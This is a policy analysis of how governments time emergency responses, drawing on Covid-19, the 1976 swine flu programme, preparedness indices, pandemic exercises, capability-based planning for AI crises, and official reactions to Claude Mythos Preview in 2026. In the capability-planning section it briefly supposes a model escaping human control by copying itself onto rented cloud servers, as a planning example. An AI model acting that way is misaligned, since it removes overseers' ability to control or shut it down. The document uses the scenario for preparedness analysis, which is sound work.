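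The statistician Simon Wood made a more specific challenge. He worked backwards from daily deaths and argued that fatal infections were already falling before the lockdown on 23 March. If so, voluntary distancing caused much of the fall in infections that the Imperial team credits to the lockdown. In *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020), scientists noted at the time that many people were keeping apart, but they were unsure whether this was enough to protect the health service.

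Wood's result weakens the case for a compulsory lockdown much more than the case for acting earlier. If advice alone could make infections fall, giving it a week earlier would also have saved many lives. Hallett thinks that milder restrictions before 16 March might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

### Why people wait

Most people underestimate exponential growth. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed volunteers five years of an invented pollution index (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index was growing about 2.7-fold each year, so the right answer was around 22,000. In tasks of this kind, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the volunteers to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

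Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) had more success with Americans in March 2020. People they warned about the bias gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and were more willing to support social distancing.

SAGE's modellers knew how epidemics grow, so this bias doesn't explain their advice. They had difficulty measuring how fast this one was growing. On 18 March, Whitty sent Johnson a paper about intensive care in London (published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). The city had 800 intensive care beds, and a little over 100 held COVID-19 patients, so patient numbers could double about three times before the beds ran out. That would take 15 days if the numbers doubled every five days, but only nine if they doubled every three.

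The same paper warned that SAGE would need two to three weeks to understand the effect of the 16 March measures. Waiting for that evidence would have used up the response window, even with the slower doubling time. By 23 March, SAGE expected London's intensive care units to reach capacity within ten days.

During a week's delay, infections grow 2.6-fold if they double every five days and fivefold if they double every three days. The Imperial estimate implies that the actual delay increased deaths only 1.9-fold, probably because people were already seeing less of each other that week.

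Officials also waited for certainty, or at least for others to act first. Containment had failed by 12 March, but Whitty did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon it, and preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. Hallett called this the wrong approach, according to Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor. Waiting is attractive because closing schools and businesses does certain and visible damage, while the deaths it prevents are a forecast. The Institute for Government's *Decision making in a crisis* (2020) found that ministers overcame their reluctance only when they had a clear goal, which was to keep the health service from being overwhelmed. By the time hospitals were close to their limit, however, many people had already caught the virus.

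Divided responsibility made waiting easier. Ministers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were responsible for health in their own nations but relied on the UK government to lead. The Cabinet Office and the health department assured Johnson that pandemic plans were robust, although an exercise in 2016 had exposed serious gaps. In mid-March the government set up new ministerial groups, and Hallett reports that for about two months it was unclear how scientific advice reached them. She recommends setting a reporting line for SAGE at the start of any future emergency.

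The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offer a broader explanation in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). A government can deal with hundreds of issues at once by leaving each to specialists, but its leaders can attend to only a few. Policy on an issue therefore changes very little for long periods, until an event or a new way of describing the problem brings it to the leaders' attention, and then it may change a great deal at once. In later work they found this pattern in US federal budgets, where most yearly changes were tiny but very large changes were more common than a normal distribution would predict.

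Baumgartner and Jones's theory fits the early response to the virus well. The Welsh Cabinet didn't discuss the virus before 25 February, and ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland were still discussing it under "any other business" that week. A month later it dominated the work of all four governments. But the theory can't predict when attention will jump, or whether the new policy will be any good.

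### Doubling in days and doubling in months

A government responding to AI has more time to gather evidence than governments had with Covid. In March 2020 infections doubled about twice a week, while METR's time horizon takes about eight months to double twice at the current pace. Infections had doubled once or twice since SAGE's data were collected. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, which is a small fraction of the time the horizon takes to double. Waiting two weeks for a better test of an AI model is therefore much more reasonable than waiting that long in an epidemic, provided that someone is running the test and attackers don't already have the model.

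A forecast of infections is also a rough forecast of deaths, because a fairly steady share of infected people die. But a time horizon describes what a model can do, and it can double without anyone being harmed. One doubling may make no difference to a hospital's safety, and the next may give criminals a tool that works against every hospital with the same software. So an official can't work out from the growth rate alone how much harm a month's delay would do.

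The available remedies also differ. Restrictions on contact can shrink an epidemic even if they start late. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, no order can reduce its capabilities, although defenders can still repair the systems it might attack. A government that decides too late on such a release may therefore have no equivalent of a lockdown.

### The epidemic that never came

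In early 1976, soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The public health scholar Harvey Fineberg told WNYC Studios that one of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. On 12 February, the CDC identified the cause as a swine flu virus, which scientists associated with the pandemic of 1918. The virus had infected several hundred soldiers.

The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote that there was a "strong possibility" of a widespread epidemic the following winter and recommended vaccinating the whole population. On 24 March, 41 days after the virus was identified, President Gerald Ford announced that the government would do so. Congress provided $135 million within about three weeks.

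*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed the decision for Joseph Califano, who became health secretary the year after it was made. The experts behind the decision later recalled that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. Russell Alexander, a professor on the CDC's advisory committee, suggested making the vaccine but holding it until there was clear evidence of a dangerous pandemic. He spoke so mildly that colleagues only vaguely remembered him mentioning a stockpile.

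Supporters of immediate vaccination had a good argument against waiting. Flu can cross a country within weeks, and the body needs about two weeks after an injection to build immunity. If the virus returned and spread widely, much of the stockpile might still be in warehouses when the epidemic peaked.

No outbreak followed during the southern hemisphere's winter. Albert Sabin, the inventor of the oral polio vaccine, had backed the programme in March, but by the summer he wanted a stockpile instead. The programme continued. When insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, Congress passed a law in August that made the federal government liable for injuries. Vaccinations began on 1 October, just over six months after Ford's announcement.

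In November, doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome among vaccinated people. The syndrome causes the immune system to attack the nerves, often leading to paralysis and sometimes death. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Schonberger and colleagues (1979) later counted 532 people who developed the syndrome after vaccination. Some would have developed it anyway, and the researchers estimated the added risk at slightly less than one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 cases in all.

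The suspension itself did harm, because officials also withheld vaccine meant to protect high-risk people against ordinary flu. Califano recalls in his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's study that, less than two weeks after taking office, he had to decide whether to release that vaccine. Public health authorities also lost credibility.

That loss can slow the next response. Hallett attributes Johnson's scepticism in early 2020 partly to the UK's earlier experience of infectious diseases. Another swine flu in 2009 proved mild for most people, after the UK had spent heavily on antiviral drugs. Two senior Canadian doctors blamed that year's "ballyhoo" on sticking rigidly to existing pandemic plans, according to Inside Story.

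The 1976 programme was fast enough to have vaccine ready before the winter when experts feared an epidemic. It failed because officials stuck to their March decision as the evidence for it weakened.

### Separating preparation from action

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize officials for deciding more in March than they had to. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and needed orders that spring to have doses ready by autumn, so the decision to produce it was urgent. The decision to inject people could have waited until late summer, when officials would know what had happened in the southern hemisphere. Sencer's proposal combined the two decisions, and once Ford had announced it on television, changing course would have looked like an admission of error.

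Alexander had also asked what evidence would make the committee change its mind, and nobody answered him. Neustadt and Fineberg discuss a similar proposal from GAO in *Reflections*, the final chapter of their study. GAO wanted the health department to set dates for formally reconsidering any programme it starts on very limited scientific evidence.

The criticism shouldn't depend on knowing that no epidemic came. The flu pandemic of 1957 killed roughly 100,000 Americans, so even a 2% chance of another one that bad meant an expected 2,000 deaths. Vaccinating the entire population would have caused about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, perhaps 100 of them fatal. Vaccinating everyone would have been defensible if the only alternative had been to do nothing. The fairer comparison is with stockpiling the vaccine, as Alexander proposed, and it depends on how many people would have died while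 waiting for their injections. The real campaign took eleven weeks to reach about 40 million people, so his plan also carried some risk. Vaccinating only the old and the sick before any outbreak would have reduced that risk.

This comparison can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the extra loss from acting later if it is, and *F* the cost of acting now if it isn't. Acting now is better when

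*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *L*).

Suppose a health ministry suspects that criminals have an AI model that can break into patient-record systems. If the suspicion is wrong, disconnecting the systems from the internet would cost £1 million in cancelled appointments. If it is right, waiting two weeks would add £19 million in damage. With these invented amounts, the ministry should disconnect the systems if it thinks the suspicion has more than a 5% chance of being right.

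Now suppose the ministry first spends £50,000 on testing backups, drafting the order and putting a technician on call at each hospital. The hospitals can then disconnect within an hour of the first attack anywhere, which reduces the extra loss from waiting to £3 million. The threshold rises to 25%, so the ministry can wait for better evidence. Much of what the UK failed to do in February 2020 was this kind of preparation, such as expanding testing and planning remote teaching for schools. Even if the virus had never spread, that preparation would have cost very little compared with a lockdown.

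The rule depends on *p*, and officials rarely have a reliable value for it. This hardly matters when all the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold is 5% and experts' estimates range from 10% to 40%, for example, they all support acting. If the estimates fall on both sides, a reversible step is usually the better choice, because the government can undo it if later evidence shows it was a mistake. Stockpiling a vaccine, for instance, lets a government wait for more evidence before giving injections, which can't be undone. A government can also lift a temporary restriction on an AI model, as the US government did 18 days after imposing one in its disputed order of June 2026.

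Reversible measures can still do lasting harm. Hallett believes the lockdowns saved lives, but she describes delayed diagnoses, lost schooling and wider inequalities that remained after the lockdowns ended. Somebody also has to end such measures, and none of the four governments had a plan for leaving lockdown when they entered it. If the health ministry disconnects its hospitals, the order should expire on a set date unless somebody renews it, and it should list the evidence that would justify renewal.

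## Do exercises and preparedness scores predict how a government performs?

In October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan reported cases of Covid-19, health security experts ranked 195 countries by how ready they were for an epidemic. The US came first and the UK second. The UK then locked down late, and most US laboratories had no working Covid-19 test throughout February 2020.

A government can judge how prepared it is for an AI emergency by scoring its staff, plans and powers, or by rehearsing an emergency to see what goes wrong. Covid-19 is the biggest test so far of whether scores or rehearsals predict how a government will perform.

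### Scoring 195 countries

*Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019) ranks countries using researchers' answers to 140 questions about each one. The questions cover six categories: prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability and government effectiveness. The researchers used only published information. When they invited all 195 countries to check the results, 16 replied.

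The average score on the first Global Health Security Index was 40.2 out of 100. The US scored 83.5 and the UK 77.9, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. Cameron and colleagues warned that no country was fully prepared and that few had shown their plans would work in a crisis.

The US results show that a score based on published documents can miss relevant information. GHS Index's *United States* gives the country 100 for response planning but 0 for exercising its plans, although the US health department spent much of 2019 running a very large pandemic exercise. The department didn't publish the results. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* acknowledges that the index also didn't account for how well individual states tested for disease and reported to Washington.

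### Scores and deaths

Early comparisons were discouraging. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between countries' scores and Covid-19 mortality. Other researchers found that countries rated as better prepared had more deaths.

Whether preparedness scores predicted death rates in the pandemic depended partly on when the two were compared. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared them in the major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person.

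Raw death counts also make well-prepared countries look worse than they are. A country with good laboratories identifies more of its Covid-19 deaths, and rich countries have more old people, who are more likely to die. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for both problems. At 300 days after a country's first case, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with 3% more deaths in the raw counts, 7% fewer after correcting for missing data, and 10% fewer after also adjusting for age. Only the last result came close to statistical significance.

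Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made both corrections for 183 countries. They used estimates of *excess deaths*, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, which depend less on whether anybody tested the dead for the virus. For each country they calculated

ratio = excess deaths / Σ (US Covid-19 death rate at age *i* × number of people aged *i*)

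A ratio of 2 means a country had twice as many deaths as it would have had at American death rates for each age. Before the age correction, the correlation between scores and excess deaths was slightly positive, at 0.11. After the correction it was −0.39, so the score accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. With income held constant, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio that was 0.21 lower.

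That result is fragile. When Ledesma and colleagues replaced their death estimates with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, the link disappeared for every category except the risk environment. Many poor countries don't record deaths reliably, so all these estimates rest partly on models. Because the researchers were testing 57 measures, they set a strict threshold for significance, a p-value of 0.0009. The overall score narrowly missed it after the income adjustment, at 0.0015. Independent confirmation would also help, because two of the researchers had co-led the index.

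By contrast, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), which used data on 177 countries, found no meaningful association between any of the preparedness indices it tested and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had lower infection rates. If the link with trust is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government might have prevented 13% of infections worldwide, and raising trust between people to Danish levels might have prevented 40%.

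Better data on deaths can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues also corrected for under-reporting with estimates from the same institute. But they adjusted for more background conditions, including smoking, air pollution and body weight, and analysed infections separately from deaths among the infected. So whether preparedness appears to matter depends on what researchers hold constant as well as on whose death estimates they use.

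The most recent study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. Across 59 countries, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link was no longer significant in most years. Some weakening was to be expected, because each group contained fewer countries and a narrower range of scores. Still, the index seems mostly to separate rich, well-run countries from poorer ones.

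British or American officials need a comparison with similar governments, and the index predicted performance poorly among those. The US had the highest score in the world, but Ledesma and colleagues place it 41st of 57 high-income countries on age-adjusted deaths. An AI preparedness index built from published strategies and laws would probably have the same weakness. The finding about trust may not apply as well to AI, because slowing a virus takes the cooperation of millions of people, whereas a few thousand technicians could repair a country's hospital software.

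### Exercise Cygnus

An exercise can expose problems that a score misses, because participants have to use their plans instead of describing them. Exercise Cygnus, held from 18 to 20 October 2016, was a rehearsal of a severe flu pandemic in the UK. More than 950 people took part, including ministers, health officials and local emergency planners. The scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, with hospitals already under great pressure.

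The participants found that the country's plans and resources would be inadequate. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), some services could not expand quickly. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could support those patients. In spring 2020, hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes in a month, many without a Covid-19 test.

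The report listed 22 lessons, some of which were assigned very loosely. For example, Public Health England gave the lesson on managing a large number of deaths to seven government departments to work on together, an arrangement that can easily lead to no department taking responsibility.

The findings stayed secret until journalists obtained the report in 2020, according to Lambert's *Video shows key UK official in 2016 anticipating “a pandemic*. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A*, the government says it accepted all 22 recommendations and had "taken forward" actions on every one. The Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had completed only eight. Both can be true, because taking an action forward doesn't mean finishing it. The National Audit Office concluded that the government had failed to act on warnings from Cygnus and an earlier exercise in 2007, according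 to City AM's *Government ‘did not act on warnings’ from pre-Covid pandemic simulations, says audit*.

This was partly because the government moved officials from pandemic planning to preparing to leave the European Union without a deal. But some of the completed work proved very useful. After Cygnus, officials drafted an emergency bill for a flu pandemic. The government based the Coronavirus Act on it, and Parliament passed the act within a week in March 2020.

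### Planning for the wrong disease

In her Module 1 report for the Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, Heather Hallett concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Planners assumed they couldn't stop a new flu virus from spreading, so they concentrated on treating the sick and managing the deaths. They gave little thought to mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or lockdowns.

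The UK had also rehearsed for a disease much closer to Covid-19. In February 2016, health officials held Exercise Alice, on an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a coronavirus. They agreed to compare quarantine with self-isolation and to study how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before. The exercise had little effect on the national strategy, which remained focused on flu.

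Hallett also blamed a confusing number of responsible bodies, and advisers who seldom challenged the prevailing view. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry Module 1 report* (2024) explains that another of her criticisms was that the health and care system had too little room to expand in a pandemic. Cygnus had exposed the same problem.

Planning for the wrong disease therefore did less damage to the exercise than to the strategy. Cygnus participants discovered a shortage of social care and a lack of emergency legislation, which would have mattered with almost any fast-spreading virus. A plan to let the virus spread was useful only if nobody could contain it. Similarly, an AI exercise about an attack on hospitals could reveal that nobody has the authority to disconnect private networks, which would matter even if the real attack hit water companies.

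### Crimson Contagion

The US exercise had similar results. From January to August 2019, the health department ran Crimson Contagion with 12 states and many federal agencies, hospitals and companies. In the scenario, tourists returning from China brought a new flu virus to Chicago, and it went on to make 110 million Americans ill and kill 586,000.

The health department was supposed to lead the response, but participants were unsure how its role fitted with that of FEMA, the federal disaster agency. They didn't know which laws or funds they could use to pay for the response. States had trouble requesting supplies, and the country couldn't make enough masks, ventilators and needles. Cities and states disagreed about closing schools.

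All these problems returned within months. The *New York Times* published the findings of a draft report on 19 March 2020, when hospitals were already short of masks. Around then, the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to FEMA.

Crimson Contagion forecast remarkably well what would go wrong. But the main exercise took place in August 2019, and no government could have built a domestic mask industry by the following March. A government could have settled who was in charge by then, because that only required a decision.

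### South Korea after MERS

South Korea learned from a real outbreak. In May 2015 a man returned from the Middle East with MERS and visited several hospitals before doctors identified the disease. The virus infected 186 people and killed 38. For more than two weeks the government refused to name the affected hospitals, so people didn't know which ones to avoid.

The public was furious, and within about a year the government had made large changes. It created a fast route for authorising diagnostic tests in an emergency. Legislators gave investigators the power to collect patients' location data and card payment records, and required the government to tell the public where infected people had been. The disease control agency got more investigators, a permanent emergency operations centre and a higher-ranking director.

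On 17 December 2019 the agency also held a tabletop exercise, in which specialists talked through an invented case of a family returning from China with pneumonia of unknown cause. They worked out how to identify and test for an unfamiliar virus, and Reuters later reported that they used this work when the first suspected case arrived in January. The quick approval of a commercial test that February also relied on the rules written after MERS. By the end of 2020 South Korea had recorded about 900 Covid-19 deaths, compared with more than 70,000 in the UK, whose population was about 30% larger.

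We can't tell from one country how much of this was due to the reforms. South Koreans were already used to wearing masks, and many remembered MERS. The new powers also harmed privacy, because neighbours could sometimes identify patients from published details of their movements.

The index did not predict the difference. South Korea ranked ninth in 2019, behind the US and the UK. The Korean case stands out because the government had made the changes before the next emergency. A deadly outbreak also creates political pressure that an exercise cannot, especially when the exercise's findings stay secret. A limited AI incident might have a similar effect if a government uses the months after it to change its laws and hire staff.

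### Is there better evidence that exercises work?

Researchers have studied exercises for decades, mostly in hospitals and public health agencies. Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed 21 studies of training hospital staff for mass-casualty incidents. Several suggested that drills could be effective, but the evidence was limited and rarely rigorous. Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed health emergency exercises and found that participants usually gained knowledge and confidence, but found much less evidence about how they performed in real emergencies.

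A questionnaire at the end of an exercise can't show how an agency will perform two years later, when half the participants have moved to other jobs. A proper trial would assign only some agencies to exercise, then compare how they all handled an emergency, but major emergencies are too rare for that. Comparing agencies that chose to exercise with those that didn't is easier but misleading, because well-run agencies probably exercise more.

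The global index allows one systematic comparison because its indicators include whether countries exercise their response plans. Ledesma and colleagues found no significant link between this indicator and excess mortality. Their estimate was in the favourable direction and larger than the one for having an emergency plan, but it was so imprecise that it is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit or even slight harm. The indicator is also a poor measure of exercising, since the US scored zero in the year it ran the Crimson Contagion exercise.

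The case for exercises therefore rests mainly on their record of finding problems. In both Cygnus and Crimson Contagion, participants identified weaknesses that caused trouble in 2020. But people may remember these two exercises because a pandemic followed, and nobody has counted the warnings from other exercises that turned out not to matter.

### Rehearsing an AI emergency

AI exercises are newer, and no government has yet been able to compare many of them with a real emergency. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the first federal tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. It held a second that September. A few months later, in January 2025, CISA used the results to publish a modest playbook on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems.

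RAND, a US policy research organisation, has run exercises in which participants act as the president's senior advisers. *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes one about deadly cyberattacks whose source is at first unclear. The attacker might be a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI system outside human control, and the right response depends heavily on who or what is responsible. Participants saw a need for faster technical analysis and for plans agreed in advance. They got stuck at the understanding stage of the response chain, before they could decide anything.

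*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies over several years. Players often raced each other and found it difficult to cooperate. The game's designers built their ideas about AI competition into the rules, so these results are weak evidence about how real governments would behave. They may be better evidence of which decisions people find hardest.

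CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends regular AI exercises for government, companies and non-profits, and a way to review incidents and learn from them. The second recommendation seems more important, given that the UK had not fully implemented the lessons of Cygnus, its 2016 pandemic exercise, when Covid-19 arrived.

In June 2026 the UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible worlds, from a "Slow Burn" to a "Take-off". Scenarios like these can keep officials from planning for only one future. However, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that they don't specify what a government would have to be able to do in each world.

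The UK's National Capabilities Assessment checks how well the government could respond to many kinds of emergencies. The 2026 assessment covered all 23 national response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team looked for faults in it. Mengesha and colleagues consider the National Capabilities Assessment the UK's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI crisis, because the national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. They also point out that no department is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

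### Capability-based planning

Most governments rank risks by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. The UK's classified risk assessment covers only the next two years and leaves out anything judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. *Capability-based planning* relies less on guessing how likely or harmful each risk is. Officials imagine many different emergencies, work out what the government would need to do in each, and prioritize the abilities needed in many of them.

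Mengesha and colleagues tried this on four kinds of AI threat: loss of control over an AI system, AI-assisted concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid picking their favourite scenarios, they chose three yes-or-no features for each kind of threat. For cyberattacks, they asked whether somebody intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated in a few hands, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Three features have eight combinations, and they planned to write one scenario for each. That should give 32 scenarios across the four threats, although the total is 28 in one place in the paper and 29 in another.

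The choice of scenarios can skew which capabilities a government plans for. In the 2000s the US government derived a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism.

The researchers then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For every capability in every scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and gives two scores from 1 to 3. Suppose an unreleased model has copied itself onto rented cloud servers, and the capability is cutting off computing power.

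| Criterion | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Applicable | Does this emergency create a need to cut off the servers? |
| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place? |
| Effectiveness (1–3) | Would it change the course of the crisis? |
| Externalities (1–3) | How badly would it harm others, such as the cloud company's other customers? |

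If the capability isn't applicable, the rater stops there. The "deployable" gate is very close to a test of whether a government can respond in time. A capability passes only if officials can find the people, powers and equipment before the damage gets much worse.

Once the ratings are complete, a government can apply whichever rule suits its attitude to risk. Under a "no-regret" rule, it favours capabilities that help at least partly in many scenarios without severe side effects. Under a "decisive-only" rule, it counts a capability only where it would change the course of the crisis. Ministers can compare rules without redoing the ratings.

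### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and judged that 12 of the 13 generally needed preparation. The gap was largest for loss of control, where a government would need something it couldn't improvise in 62% of the combinations of scenario and capability. The figure for cyberattacks was only 36%, probably because governments already have some of the right institutions.

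Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all were ready would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. The true chance would probably be higher, because capabilities aren't independent and a well-organised government is likely to have many of them. Still, a government that is fairly good at everything could often fail a test that requires this many capabilities.

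Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. The decisive-only rule gave a very different result, with mobilising institutions decisive in only 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models decisive in 32%. Coordination seems useful in almost every scenario but rarely enough to end a crisis.

Mengesha and colleagues stress that these results are illustrative and the ranking is tentative. Their main aim was to show that the method works. They wrote the scenarios, chose the capabilities and assigned the ratings themselves. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, they chose the more severe one, which probably makes preparation look more necessary. They also assumed a generally competent government, so the results don't show what the UK or US government can do.

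The claim that one missing capability would make the whole response fail also seems too strong, because it rests on treating "necessary" as a yes-or-no question. In many emergencies a partial response prevents some harm, as when a ministry repairs most of its hospitals in time.

The team also checked its scenarios against *AI Scenarios 2030* and found that each could occur in at least two of its five worlds. But most fit the "Take-off" world much better than the "Slow Burn" world, so an official who expects slow progress could reasonably object that the exercise assumes faster progress than she is planning for.

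Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing a lead institution now for each kind of crisis, and checking which companies, regulators and allies would take part in the response. These steps are the simplest they propose and may be the most useful. Both are cheap, and both address the confusion over leadership in the Crimson Contagion exercise.

### From finding a gap to closing it

Exercises are best at testing the middle of the response chain, where officials decide and authorise. If a facilitator asks who can order a private hospital to disconnect its servers and three officials give different answers, the facilitator has quickly found a problem. Asking which law permits the order may reveal another. Tabletop exercises are a poor test of whether a government can obtain equipment and carry out the work, because participants can say that engineers have arrived without anyone having to hire them.

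An exercise also can't show whether the government will fix the problems the exercise reveals. That depends on money, competing crises and whether anybody is held accountable for delays. Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months and an action plan within six that lists who will do what. The government held a large pandemic exercise, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

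Three years is a long interval for AI when time horizons double about every four months. Mengesha and colleagues recommend revisiting the scenarios whenever AI development passes signposts agreed in advance, which makes more sense than revisiting them on a fixed schedule.

A government's record of completing recommendations from past exercises might predict its performance better than its preparedness score does. Nobody appears to have tested this across many countries, and completing trivial recommendations would prove little, but this record is easy to collect if exercise reports are public. An official who wants to know whether the health ministry could respond to an AI-run attack could start by asking what it has done about the problems found in its last exercise.

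## What did governments do when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026?

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. Officials now had a real AI emergency to respond to. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, warned the heads of several large banks that same day. The Federal Reserve was still asking for access to the model 99 days later.

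### A model that finds hidden flaws

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose skill at programming also makes it very good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times.

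Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon and feared that it would spread to people who would misuse it. It decided not to release models this capable to the general public until it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous uses. Meanwhile, it gave Mythos Preview to defenders through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

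Anthropic held the model back before any government had asked it to, as far as the public record shows. This gave organisations more time to respond, but it helped those on the list more than those that had to wait for their suppliers to issue fixes.

### When the window opened and when it might close

Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones after about four to eight months. If that pattern held, anyone could run a model as capable as Mythos Preview starting sometime between early August and early December 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) allowed slightly more time, predicting that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It was safest for hospitals and banks to assume they had only until August to prepare.

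The window also opened before 7 April. An article on Ubiratã Online reports that *Fortune* discovered a draft Anthropic blog post describing the model's hacking ability in late March, and that shares in cybersecurity companies fell. Some Glasswing partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. Counting from the announcement therefore understates governments' response times by at least a week.

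| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Treasury and Federal Reserve warn bank chiefs | 0 |
| April | UK AISI publishes its test of the model | Less than 24 |
| Mid-April | US Treasury seeks access; European Commission is in talks | About 7 to 10 |
| 20 May | Bloomberg reports a pause in some US bank examinations | 43 |
| 29 May | Commission officials meet Anthropic, which then offers access | 52 |
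| 15 July | Federal Reserve still has no access | 99 |
| 10 September | Commission confirms that its cybersecurity agency is testing Mythos 5 | 156 |

Officials in Canada and India also held meetings about the model. Every entry in the table up to 15 July falls within even the shortest estimate of the window, 122 days. But most of these entries are meetings, tests and requests, which don't repair software.

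### A warning without a record

The bank meeting was the fastest response. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, who then chaired the Federal Reserve, wanted to make sure the banks were preparing for Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. That made it easier to gather them at short notice. The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. JPMorgan's chief executive couldn't attend, but his bank was already a Glasswing partner.

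Officials could act this quickly partly because Anthropic had told them about the model before the launch. It had briefed senior officials and consulted the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, according to Ovais Rehman Shah's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Shah criticises the meeting for producing no written record, rules or public statement. If one of the five banks later suffers a serious attack, its shareholders might argue that the board ignored a warning from the country's top financial officials. Without a record, neither side could easily prove what the warning was.

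Shah wants regulators to say in advance what would justify such a meeting and who must attend, including large energy and health organisations. After the meeting, regulators would send everyone present a confidential summary, and each organisation's board would have to document its response. He acknowledges that officials have reasons to avoid paperwork, since courts can demand it and it may limit what regulators can do later. But the banks' lawyers will write their own interpretations of the meeting anyway.

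The summary seems the most useful of these proposals, because officials can write one afterwards without delaying the warning. They could also send it to the thousands of smaller banks that had no one at the meeting. Detailed rules about when to meet are riskier, since staff might spend days deciding whether a new model qualifies. Shah answers that regulators could still call a meeting in other circumstances.

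### Why the UK could test the model so soon

AISI had early access to Mythos Preview. It had been running the same kinds of hacking test on AI models since 2023, so it could compare the new model with older ones, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains.

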